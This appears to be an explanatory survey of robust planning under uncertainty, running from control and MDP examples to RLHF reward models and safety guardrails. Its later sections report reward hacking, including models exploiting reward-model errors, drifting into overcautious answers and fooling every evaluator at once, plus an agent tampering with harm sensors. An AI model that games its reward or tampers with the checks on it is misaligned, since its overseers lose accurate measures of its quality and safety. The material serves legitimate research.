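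The exact limit can't go lower without failing too often, because a machine with a break probability of 0.65 would produce three or fewer breaks in ten services about 2.5% of the time. A prior or a formula shared with other machines might justify a lower figure, but only by adding information that could be wrong. Otherwise the operator needs more records. If 1,000 services produced 300 breaks, the same calculation would lower the limit to 0.33.

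## How much performance does worst-case planning give up?

Planning for the worst case can understate what a policy will earn, and it can also lead the planner to choose a worse one. In the machine example, the robust policy is to keep running a worn machine, and the L1 ball guarantees it a return of 42.0 at 95% confidence. If the learned model is exactly right, this policy earns 52.6, which is 10.6 more than the guarantee. Servicing the machine would earn 64.3, so the operator gives up 11.7 by following the robust policy.

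Caution changes the planner's choice only when the set lowers the estimated returns of some actions more than others, as it does for servicing, which has ten records. If two actions have estimated returns of 0.7 and 0.6 and the set lowers both by 0.2, the planner still picks the first. However, a low forecast can lead to a worse decision when somebody compares it with a figure from elsewhere. A manager whose existing policy is known to earn 0.55 would reject a new policy with a guarantee of 0.5, even if it would actually earn 0.7.

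### When the set is too large

Suppose each of three treatments either succeeds, which is worth 10, or fails, which is worth nothing. Their estimated success rates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Doing nothing is worth 0.5 for certain. An L1 ball lets the opponent move half its radius from success to failure, which gives these guaranteed values:

| Radius | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C | Do nothing |
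|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a radius of 1.8, the planner does nothing, although the data clearly favour treatment A. If the planner had to pick a treatment, all three would tie at zero, and the choice would depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the software lists them.

In a problem with many steps, if the set contains every model, the worst case for each action is a move to the worst possible next state, so the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Sets this large are easy to produce by accident. In the problem with 1,000 states and four actions, the standard formula gives an L1 radius of 2 or more, which excludes no models, until the planner has about 352 records for a state-action pair.

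### The case for trusting the estimate

The best argument for the nominal policy comes from *linear-quadratic control*, a standard problem in control engineering. The state x and the action u are lists of numbers, and the system moves according to

next x = Ax + Bu + noise

The engineer wants a controller that minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises large states and large actions. If the matrices A and B are known, the best controller is u = Kx, and the engineer finds the matrix K by solving the Riccati equation, this problem's version of the Bellman equation. When A and B are unknown, the engineer estimates them from experiments. Suppose each estimate is within ε of the true matrix.

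In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) designed a robust controller that stabilises every system within the error bound ε. They proved that, for small enough ε, this controller's cost exceeds the best controller's by an amount at most proportional to ε. Since ε shrinks like 1/√N with N experiments, so does this bound on the excess cost.

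Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, then proved that the nominal controller does better once ε is small enough. Its excess cost is at most proportional to ε², and so to 1/N. With a hundred times as many experiments, the robust controller's bound falls by a factor of 10 and the nominal controller's by a factor of 100. The reasoning goes as follows:

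1. An error of ε in A and B changes the solution of the Riccati equation by at most a constant times ε.
2. K depends smoothly on that solution, so the error in K is also at most a constant times ε.
3. The true cost is lowest at the best K, where its slope is zero. A small departure from the best K therefore raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the departure.

The third step requires actions that can vary smoothly. When the operator can only service the machine or keep running it, a small error in the model usually causes no loss, because the better action still ranks higher. But if the two actions are nearly equal in value, the error can reverse their ranking, and the loss can then be proportional to ε.

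*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an example small enough to calculate by hand. The state x is a single number, which the system multiplies by a = 1.05 at each step before adding the action u and noise. The cost per step is x² + 1000u², and only a is unknown. With a noise variance of 1, the best controller has an average cost of 112.4. The table shows the excess cost of the nominal controller for various estimates of a. The last column gives the results of a simple cautious rule, which designs the controller for a value 0.05 above the estimate. In this example, a controller designed for the largest plausible a also stabilises the system for every smaller plausible value.

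| Estimate of a (true value 1.05) | Excess cost, nominal | Excess cost, cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | no limit | 2.4 |
| 1.02 | 217 | 8.0 |
| 1.03 | 29.6 | 15.3 |
| 1.04 | 4.4 | 23.7 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 32.8 |
| 1.06 | 2.4 | 42.4 |

When the estimate is near the true value, the nominal controller has a much lower cost. Halving the error again, from 0.01 to 0.005, would cut its excess cost from 4.4 to 0.9, slightly more than the fourfold drop expected from the ε² rule. But the cost rises steeply as the estimate falls further below the true value. At an estimate of 1.01, the controller corrects the state too weakly, so the state grows by about 0.75% at each step and the cost grows without limit. At an estimate of 1.09, which is equally far above the true value, the excess cost would be only 23.7.

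### Where the two methods cross over

Mania and colleagues point out the weakness themselves. Both guarantees require a small ε, but the nominal controller's requires a much smaller one, and they conclude that robustness matters when the error is moderate. In the example above, the guarantee for Dean and colleagues' controller holds for errors up to about 0.01. The explicit formula for the nominal controller requires an error below about one in a million, even if the unspecified constant in the theorem is only 1. (The formula is far too strict here, since the nominal controller really stabilises the system until the estimate is about 0.034 too low. Mania and colleagues chose a short formula over a tight one.)

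The constants in this example are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the robust controller's excess cost is at most 10ε. The nominal controller's is at most 200ε², but this bound holds only if ε is no more than 0.08. Suppose also that N records give ε = 1/√N.

| Records | ε | Robust bound | Nominal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 2 | none |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | none |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
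| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The bounds cross at 400 records. If the nominal constant were 2,000 instead of 200, they would cross at 40,000.

To use such a table, an engineer needs to know ε, and an error bound is the only way to put an upper limit on ε from data. The constants also depend on the true A and B, which the engineer doesn't know. So a controller that has to come with a guarantee still needs an error bound, despite the ε² result. But the result does mean that an engineer who has plenty of data and can tolerate an occasional failure probably gives up performance by being cautious.

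Dean and colleagues simulated a slightly unstable system with three states and repeated the estimation and design 100 times. With data from 60 runs of six steps each, the nominal controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. In those repetitions, it often outperformed the robust controllers. The design process gave no warning when the nominal controller failed to stabilise the system, although a user could run a separate check for stability. With the robust method, the user learns during design if the uncertainty is too large for the method to find a controller.

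Dean and colleagues also tried a controller that had to be stable for every model in the set but otherwise made no allowance for the error. It did almost ten times better than the fully robust version. According to Mania and colleagues, this is because the stability requirement no longer restricts the design when the error is small, so the method in effect returns the nominal controller. This suggests that a sensible compromise is to be cautious about disaster and trust the estimate for everything else. Dean and colleagues had no bound on how much data the stability-only version needs.

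Fujinami and colleagues later proved that a robust controller can also achieve an excess cost proportional to 1/N, so robustness does not require the slower 1/√N rate. Their controller minimises the largest gap from the best controller for each model in the set, instead of the largest cost. The robust and nominal bounds still differ in their constants. The nominal controller's bound adds up the effects of errors in all d unknown parameters, while the robust controller's bound multiplies the largest effect by d. In the three-state system, where d is 18, the robust constant could be between 1 and 18 times the nominal one. Fujinami and colleagues believe that some gap is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

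A test on the same three-state system used 500 random seeds. The robust controller and domain randomisation, which drew its models from the confidence ellipsoid, both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than the nominal controller. With more data, domain randomisation eventually matched the nominal controller's rate of improvement, while the robust controller improved more slowly. Domain randomisation therefore looks like the best of the three for this system, but its early advantage has not been proved mathematically.

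Similar results exist for harder control problems. In *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2020) study controllers that receive only noisy measurements of the state. For systems that are stable without control, they bound their robust controller's excess cost by a multiple of ε. They note that the nominal controller achieves ε² for these systems too, but without a guarantee of stability. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) proves the ε² bound for a wider class of cost functions, again only when the model error is below a threshold that depends on the true system.

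For nonlinear systems, engineers often use *model predictive control*, which makes a new short-term plan at every step. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, bound how far a nominal version falls short of the best controller, in terms of the model error and how far ahead it plans. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) shows that a nominal controller that keeps updating its model has some robustness without an uncertainty set, because frequent replanning corrects small errors. Its robustness still depends on the size of its prediction errors.

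### Replacing bus engines

Few studies use real data to measure how much performance worst-case planning gives up. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) does so for a well-known problem in economics, in which a manager decides each month whether to maintain a bus or replace its engine. Maintenance costs more as the mileage rises, and replacement resets the mileage to zero. The data are 4,292 monthly odometer readings from 37 buses. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the maintenance and replacement costs above the original estimates, because otherwise uncertainty about mileage would hardly have affected the decisions.

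One study of engine replacement put a relative-entropy ball around the observed distribution of monthly mileage and varied the ball's confidence level. It sized each ball for 55 observations, the average number per mileage level. The robust policies kept old engines longer. At 75,000 miles, the nominal policy chose maintenance 25% of the time, compared with 43% for the robust policy at 95% confidence.

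If the buses really followed the worst distribution in the 95% ball, the nominal policy would do about 14% worse than its own forecast. That figure doesn't measure the benefit of switching to a robust policy. In a direct comparison, the nominal policy beat the 95% policy until the true distribution was as bad as the worst one in the 50% ball. A less cautious policy, designed for the 50% ball, began to beat the nominal policy when the true distribution was as bad as the worst one in a ball of about 20%.

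Blesch and Eisenhauer then asked which confidence level a manager should choose before seeing any data. They took a grid of possible true distributions, simulated 100 datasets of 55 observations from each, and measured how well each policy really performed. The answer depended on how they combined the results:

| Criterion | Best confidence level |
|---|---|
| Highest average performance under the worst true distribution | 0.36 |
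| Smallest shortfall from the best achievable, under the worst true distribution | 0.1 |
| Highest average over all distributions, equally weighted | 0 (the nominal policy) |

None of these confidence levels is near the usual 95%. Even a manager who cared only about the worst true distribution did best with a set that excludes the true distribution more than half the time. The exact numbers depend on this problem's costs, but the reason applies more generally. A robust planner maximises the worst case for the one dataset it has, while this test averages over datasets, and in most of them the estimate is not badly wrong. A manager who has to promise a minimum return still can't use a confidence level of 0.36, because a guarantee at that level is too weak to support a useful promise.

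### Intervals with and without a guarantee

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022) measured policies and their forecasts separately. Their learner gathers its own data and can compute a robust policy at any time. They compared several ways of turning counts into a range for each transition probability, including Hoeffding's inequality, with a 99% guarantee for the whole model, and a Bayesian interval with no such guarantee.

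The Bayesian method starts with a range from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and gives it the weight of five to ten earlier records. It uses ten when new data agree with the range and five when they conflict, which lets the range widen again. For three breaks in ten services, the lower limit is (10 × 0.0001 + 3)/20 ≈ 0.15 and the upper limit is (10 × 0.9999 + 3)/20 ≈ 0.65. For 300 breaks in 1,000 services, the limits are 0.297 and 0.307.

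This second range is much too narrow for a confidence interval. An estimate from 1,000 services typically varies by about 0.014, while the whole range is only 0.01 wide. If the true probability is 0.3, a range calculated this way will contain it only about 24% of the time. A single Hoeffding interval at 99% confidence would extend 0.05 on either side of the estimate.

The narrow intervals still did well in tests. Suilen and colleagues ran each method 100 times on problems that included a betting game, aircraft collision avoidance and a chain of 30 states. The Bayesian intervals led to the best policy first in every problem, although Hoeffding intervals were about as fast on two of them. On the chain, both types of interval recovered from early mistakes after about 100 runs through the environment, while a version of UCRL2, which uses wider sets, took about 100,000.

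The forecasts from all the interval methods were usually below the true performance. Narrow intervals can still give safe forecasts because robust planning assumes the worst end of every interval at once. Forecasts from point estimates were less reliable and often exceeded the policy's true performance. In a betting game that the player wins 20% of the time, point estimates also led to poor policies until the learner had played almost 10,000 games. The robust methods started with the best policy, which is not to play, because worst-case planning assumes that bets will lose.

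### Improving on a known policy

Often a new policy only has to perform at least as well as the one already in use, called the *baseline*, rather than have the best worst-case performance. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline. Their method can keep the baseline in some states and replace it in others.

Suppose a process visits two states once each. In the first, a new action improves on the baseline by between 1 and 3. In the second, which has few records, a new action could be anywhere from 2 worse to 8 better than the baseline. The nominal policy switches in both states for an estimated gain of 5, but it could lose 1. A manager who had to accept or reject that whole policy would reject it, even though switching only in the first state guarantees a gain of at least 1.

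Comparing both policies under the same model also prevents the common mistake of rejecting a better policy. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in the first state. Both policies then reach a second state, where they take the same action and receive either +10 or −10, depending on which of two models is correct. The usual test compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (+10) and rejects the new policy, even though it earns 1 more than the baseline under either model.

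Sometimes only a random choice between actions can guarantee an improvement. Suppose one new action gains 1 under the first of two models and nothing under the second, while another does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

Petrik and colleagues prove that their policy's shortfall from the best policy is never larger than the baseline's. The model's errors in the states that the baseline and the best policy visit also limit this shortfall. The limit for the nominal policy depends on the largest error anywhere in the model, and the nominal policy may perform worse than the baseline.

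Finding the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement is NP-hard, so the paper also proposes an approximation. It treats the learned model as exact for every action that the baseline takes and keeps the error bounds for all other actions. The problem then becomes an ordinary robust MDP. This is reasonable if the data came from running the baseline, because the baseline's actions will have many records. If those actions have few records, the true model may lie outside the smaller set of models that the approximation considers, and the safety proof no longer applies.

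Petrik and colleagues tested the shortcut on a model of customers using a website, averaging over 40 runs. With few samples, the nominal policy could be much worse than the baseline, while the shortcut reliably beat the baseline. It also did better than the standard robust method, which often fell back on the baseline everywhere. In a second test, the planner bought and sold energy using a battery. The battery's physics was known, so only the movements between ten price levels were uncertain. The shortcut gave the best results in most cases, though that test averaged only five runs.

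### The data needed when the designer chooses the radius

Robustness can also cost extra data. If the designer chooses the radius to prepare for a changed environment, the planner still has to estimate the centre of the set. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples from a simulator a planner needs to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible. They compared this with the number needed to find a policy within ε of the best for the simulator itself. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary learning needs about

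SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The answer depends on the distance that defines the set. For the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, Shi and colleagues proved that a planner with radius σ needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²)

Learning a robust policy never takes more samples than ordinary learning, and at γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it takes a tenth as many. The opponent can send a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step, so events in the distant future have less effect on the robust value. Robust values therefore differ between states by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)), or about 9, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. Estimating smaller differences to the same accuracy takes fewer samples.

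The robust problem is easier to learn partly because it ignores differences between actions that would matter in the real environment, so needing less data doesn't mean that the robust policy is better. As σ approaches 1, for example, the uncertainty set grows to include every model, and the planner needs almost no data on transitions because it chooses by immediate reward alone.

With the chi-square divergence, learning a robust policy can require much more data than ordinary learning. At a radius of about 1, it needs about SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, which is 100 times the ordinary figure when γ = 0.99. For other radii, the number of samples that Shi and colleagues prove sufficient is still larger than the number they prove necessary.

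The two distances treat rare events differently. Suppose a disastrous fault has a probability p of 0.0001 in the simulator. A chi-square ball of radius 1 lets the opponent raise this to p + √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.01, a hundred times the original. But with 1,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that the fault never appears in the data. Its estimated probability is then zero, the opponent can't raise it, and the planner ignores a fault that its set was supposed to cover. A total variation ball of radius 0.01 lets the opponent raise the probability to about 0.01 whether or not the fault appears in the data, as long as the planner lists it as a possible outcome.

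## Can the errors of learned reward models and large neural models be bounded?

In the problems so far, the planner knew the rewards and had to learn how the environment responds. With a language model, the next state is usually known, because the state is the text so far and the action is an answer added to it. Developers instead have to learn the reward, meaning how good the answer is, from human judgements.

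### Training against a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes in three stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores each answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

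The second stage normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

Pr(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A reward gap of 1 means people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The third stage maximises the average score minus β times the relative entropy between the new language model and the original one. A large β keeps the new model close to the original.

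Like any learned model, the reward model has errors, and training moves the language model towards answers whose scores are too high. Developers call this *reward hacking*. According to Miao and colleagues, the score and the real quality typically rise together at first, but later the score keeps rising while the answers become repetitive or overcautious.

The damage a reward model's error can do depends on how far the language model moves from its original probabilities. In the ideal result of the third stage, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If scores span 5 points, no answer becomes more than e^(5/β) times as likely as before, which is 148 times at β = 1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.5. This factor bounds the coverage ratio, so the reward model's average error can grow by up to the same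 factor.

A milder method, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than n times as likely, so if the reward model's error averages 0.05 on the original answers, it averages at most 0.8 on the answers selected with n = 16. The bound holds for any neural network, but using it requires knowing the average error measured against the true reward, which human comparisons measure only indirectly.

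### Low average error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved that if the data cover every state and action, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret.

A policy can perform badly even when the reward model's average error is small. Suppose there are two possible answers. The good answer is worth 5 and makes up 99.99% of the data, and the reward model scores it correctly. The bad answer is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 10. The average error is only 0.001, yet a policy that maximises the score always gives the bad answer and loses 5. If each answer made up at least 1% of the data, an average error of 0.001 would mean that neither answer's error could exceed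 0.1, so the policy could lose at most 0.2.

So the error has to be small compared with the share of the rarest answer. This requirement is hopeless for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of length 100, and the rarest can't have a share above about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

Fluri and colleagues also showed that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from the original policy. Suppose the original model in the two-answer example gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. After ideal training, it gives the bad answer 1.5% of the time with β = 1 and 69% of the time with β = 0.5. The penalty helps, but the developer would have to know the size of the error to choose a safe β.

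### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The robust remedy is to put an uncertainty set around the reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum θᵀφ of known features φ of the prompt and answer. They fit the weights θ to the comparisons and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, much like the one for linear systems. The worst reward in the ellipsoid has a simple form:

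min θᵀφ = θ̂ᵀφ − f √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

Here f is the radius and the matrix Σ measures how much the compared answers differed in each direction, so the worst case is the estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, Zhu and colleagues measure the features relative to a reference answer. Otherwise a feature that all the compared answers share would look completely uncertain, even though it can't affect the choice between them.

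Suppose that adding a worked example or citations might improve a plain answer. People preferred the answer with a worked example to the plain one in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and the answer with citations in eight of ten. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each feature's estimated gain over the plain answer is the logarithm of wins over losses, with a standard error of approximately √(1/wins + 1/losses). An ellipsoid that contains both true gains with about 95% probability extends 2.45 standard errors from the estimates in each direction.

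| Answer | Estimated reward | Standard error | Worst reward in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a worked example | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| With citations | 1.39 | 0.79 | −0.55 |

The ordinary method chooses the citations, and the pessimistic method chooses the worked example. If people had instead preferred the citations in 800 of 1,000 comparisons, the estimate would still be 1.39 but its worst case would be 1.19, and both methods would choose the citations. (The normal approximation behind these figures is rough for ten comparisons.)

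Zhu and colleagues prove that ignoring the uncertainty can cause a loss that more data doesn't remove. Their example has four possible answers, with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the n comparisons are between the first two answers, and the last is between the second and third. About 27% of the time, the second answer wins that last comparison by luck. The fitted reward then gives too much weight to the feature that the first two answers share, and the planner picks one of them. Its expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is, because more comparisons of the first two answers provide no information about their shared feature. The pessimistic planner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

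### What the guarantee assumes

The first premise is that the reward is linear in fixed features. For a language model, these features are usually the outputs of the second-to-last layer. Keeping them fixed means training only the final weights, but in practice developers often train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that depends on the reward function's curvature and doesn't shrink with more comparisons. They left open how to remove it. Even in the linear case, the radius f contains an unspecified constant, so the theorem gives the rate at which the bound shrinks but not a number that a developer could use.

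The bound also depends on how different the rewards can be. If one answer is much better than another, people nearly always choose it, so their choices hardly distinguish a reward gap of 9 from a gap of 10. The number of comparisons required grows with (2 + e^g + e^(−g))², where g is the largest possible gap. Raising g from 2 to 10 multiplies that number by about five million.

The second premise is that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the raters of one kind of answer are careless and choose at random. If the true gap is 2, careful raters pick the better answer 88% of the time, but the whole group does so only 69% of the time. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the group's choices would then give a gap of 0.8. Another kind of answer with a true gap of 1, judged only by careful raters, would appear better. More comparisons would narrow the uncertainty set around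 the wrong values.

The third premise is that the data cover the best answers. As with other pessimistic planners, the data don't need to cover the rest. But if nobody has compared answers similar to the best ones, the planner will avoid them, and the theorem allows a large loss.

### Pessimistic best-of-n selection

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, relax the second premise. They multiply the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability that depends on the rater's characteristics, such as age or familiarity with language models, and estimate this reliability together with the reward. Their *pessimistic best-of-n* rule draws n answers and returns the one with the highest lower confidence limit for its reward.

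The guarantee is asymptotic, so the stated confidence is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. It still assumes a linear reward with fixed features, and it requires the fitting procedure to start near the true values. In simulations with three reward weights, 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600.

The language-model test had 2,048 reward weights and about 34,000 training comparisons. A 95% interval for one answer chosen in advance extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. A union bound that covers the lower limits of 128 candidates at once needs about 3.4 standard errors. An ellipsoid that covers all 2,048 weights, and so every possible answer, needs about 46 standard errors.

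Liu and colleagues had a language model write 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and scored the selected answers with a separate, stronger reward model. Pessimism raised the score in 17 of 20 comparisons, with gains of 0.7% to 2.2% for the plain best-of-n rule. But it did not stop what looks like reward hacking. When the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, the score of the selected answers fell from 295 to 244 without pessimism and from 300 to 250 with it.

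Miao and colleagues use a similar penalty during training. They observe that hacked answers lie unusually far from the original model's answers in the reward model's internal features, so they penalise that distance, which has the same form as √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). They show that using this penalty is equivalent to optimising a pessimistic objective in that feature space. The evidence that hacked answers lie far away is empirical, from tests on four language models and 15 datasets. A hacked answer with normal-looking features would receive no penalty.

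### Ensembles of reward models

When developers train the whole network, they can't compute Σ, so they often measure uncertainty by how much several reward models disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this method in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five networks that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On a summarisation task, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models built on different pretrained networks gave their top score to different summaries in a list of 16 more than half the time.

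Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, and did so more effectively when their members were pretrained separately. They did not eliminate it, because all members shared some errors. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble generally worked worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

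*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which a language model was trained on the judgements of several other models instead of on known correct answers. The combined reward was smoother than the reward from a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell. The language model had apparently found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

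Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ways of combining an ensemble from one formula. An imaginary opponent may replace the believed distribution of the reward with a worse one, but pays β times the relative entropy between the two. The resulting worst case is

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

If the reward has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). For an ensemble, the formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the opponent's penalty and for the policy's penalty on leaving the original model. The reward estimate is then more pessimistic when the policy is freer to move, which is sensible, but they acknowledge that the two numbers need not be equal.

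This is a heuristic with no stated coverage. The penalty depends on an estimate of σ², which has a typical error of 71% with five reward models, even if the models are independent draws from the right distribution. Reducing that error to 10% would take 201 models. The normal approximation can also be very inaccurate. If eight of ten models score an answer at 1 and the other two at −1, then at β = 0.1 the exact formula gives −0.84, but the approximation gives −2.96, far below any score in the ensemble.

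### Pessimism without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons. It can still overoptimise, since the fitted language model implies a reward for every answer. Earlier pessimistic versions had guarantees only if the developers knew the distribution that produced the compared answers, or a policy close to it. Developers often don't know this, for example when the answers come from another company's model.

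*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement with a method called PEPO. It splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a language model on each. It then puts the models on a common scale and gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns it. An answer that only some of the models favour therefore becomes unlikely.

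Their guarantee is finite-sample, so it holds for a stated number of comparisons, but it covers only a finite list of prompts and answers. With X prompts, A answers, N comparisons and rewards between 0 and R, the shortfall from any chosen policy is at most about

√( C · e^R · X · A² · ln(1/δ) / N )

ignoring constants and logarithms. C measures how well the data cover that one policy, whereas ordinary direct preference optimisation needs data that cover every policy. For 100 prompts with ten answers each, R = 5, δ = 0.05 and the best possible coverage (C = 1), a shortfall of 0.1 would take about 440 million comparisons. Barla and colleagues report a conjecture that the factor e^R is unavoidable when the data are fixed in advance.

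PEPO worked with far less data than that. On Llama, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, its answers beat the original model's 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier pessimistic methods. The win rate of ordinary direct preference optimisation rose and then fell as training continued, while PEPO's levelled off. However, these experiments used two or three models and an approximation that combines them one token at a time, whereas the theorem would require 43 models and the exact combination even for the small problem above. Extending the guarantee beyond finite lists when the data distribution is unknown remains an open problem.

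Developers can also certify the finished language model directly, like any other fixed policy, by having people compare its answers with the original model's on about 600 fresh prompts. But this comparison measures only what people prefer, and 600 answers will probably not reveal a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

### Proving safety against a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) address rare and severe harms. They propose building AI systems with three additional components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* either proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model or bounds the probability that it does.

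Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also suggest that a self-driving car with a million safe miles probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. However, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three per million, and a car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. They add that a safe record could also stop predicting the failure rate if human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

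A proof has a different weakness, since it applies to the real world only if the world model does. The machine operator's world model is a table of transition probabilities, and the logbook provides an error bound for each entry. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, the definition requires a model of every potential effect relevant to the specification. Nobody has a logbook of independent records for such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say we should assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

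Dalrymple and colleagues do not require the world model to be exact. It can be a set or a distribution of models, and it should overestimate the possible effects where that is feasible. This is another uncertainty set, with the same drawback of making the policy more cautious. The specification can also be wrong, since a proof that a system causes no "harm" is only as good as the formal definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a distribution over them.

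They also mention redundancy as a way to strengthen a safety case, and suggest that an ensemble of models for detecting malicious inputs might provide it. If two detectors each miss 1% of dangerous inputs and their failures are independent, both miss only one in 10,000, but if they miss the same inputs, the combined rate is still 1%. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors shared by every member of their ensembles, which is a reason to doubt that the detectors' failures would be independent.

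### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a way to perform verification while the system runs. Their guardrail uses many hypotheses about the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It blocks the action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis puts that probability above a threshold. The proof assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and has a prior probability P greater than zero.

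1. As data arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weight of each hypothesis. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected value of 1/(its weight) never increases.
2. This quantity starts at 1/P, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δP) is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the truth therefore never falls below δP.
3. Rank the hypotheses by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a share α of the total for itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δP, the kept set contains the truth at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.
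4. The highest probability of harm in the kept set is then at least the true one.

The last step repeats the two-line robust guarantee, with harm in place of return. The bound does not require independent data, so it still holds when the agent chooses its own actions and changes its policy.

This guarantee requires caution. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 0.05, α must be below about one in 20,000. If the true hypothesis were a 1,000-bit program with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, α would have to be below 10⁻³⁰², and some hypothesis in the kept set would probably predict harm from almost any action.

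Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated choice among ten actions, with 1,024 possible reward rules and an "explosion" whenever the reward exceeded a limit. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and reward was low. When α was close to one, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of one half. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averages the harm probability over all hypotheses.

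Two hypotheses about harm may also fit the data equally well. For example, one might predict when harm occurs and the other when sensors *record* harm, and their predictions match as long as the sensors work. With a small enough α, the kept set will probably include both, and the guardrail can then block a first attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

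### When no hypothesis is true

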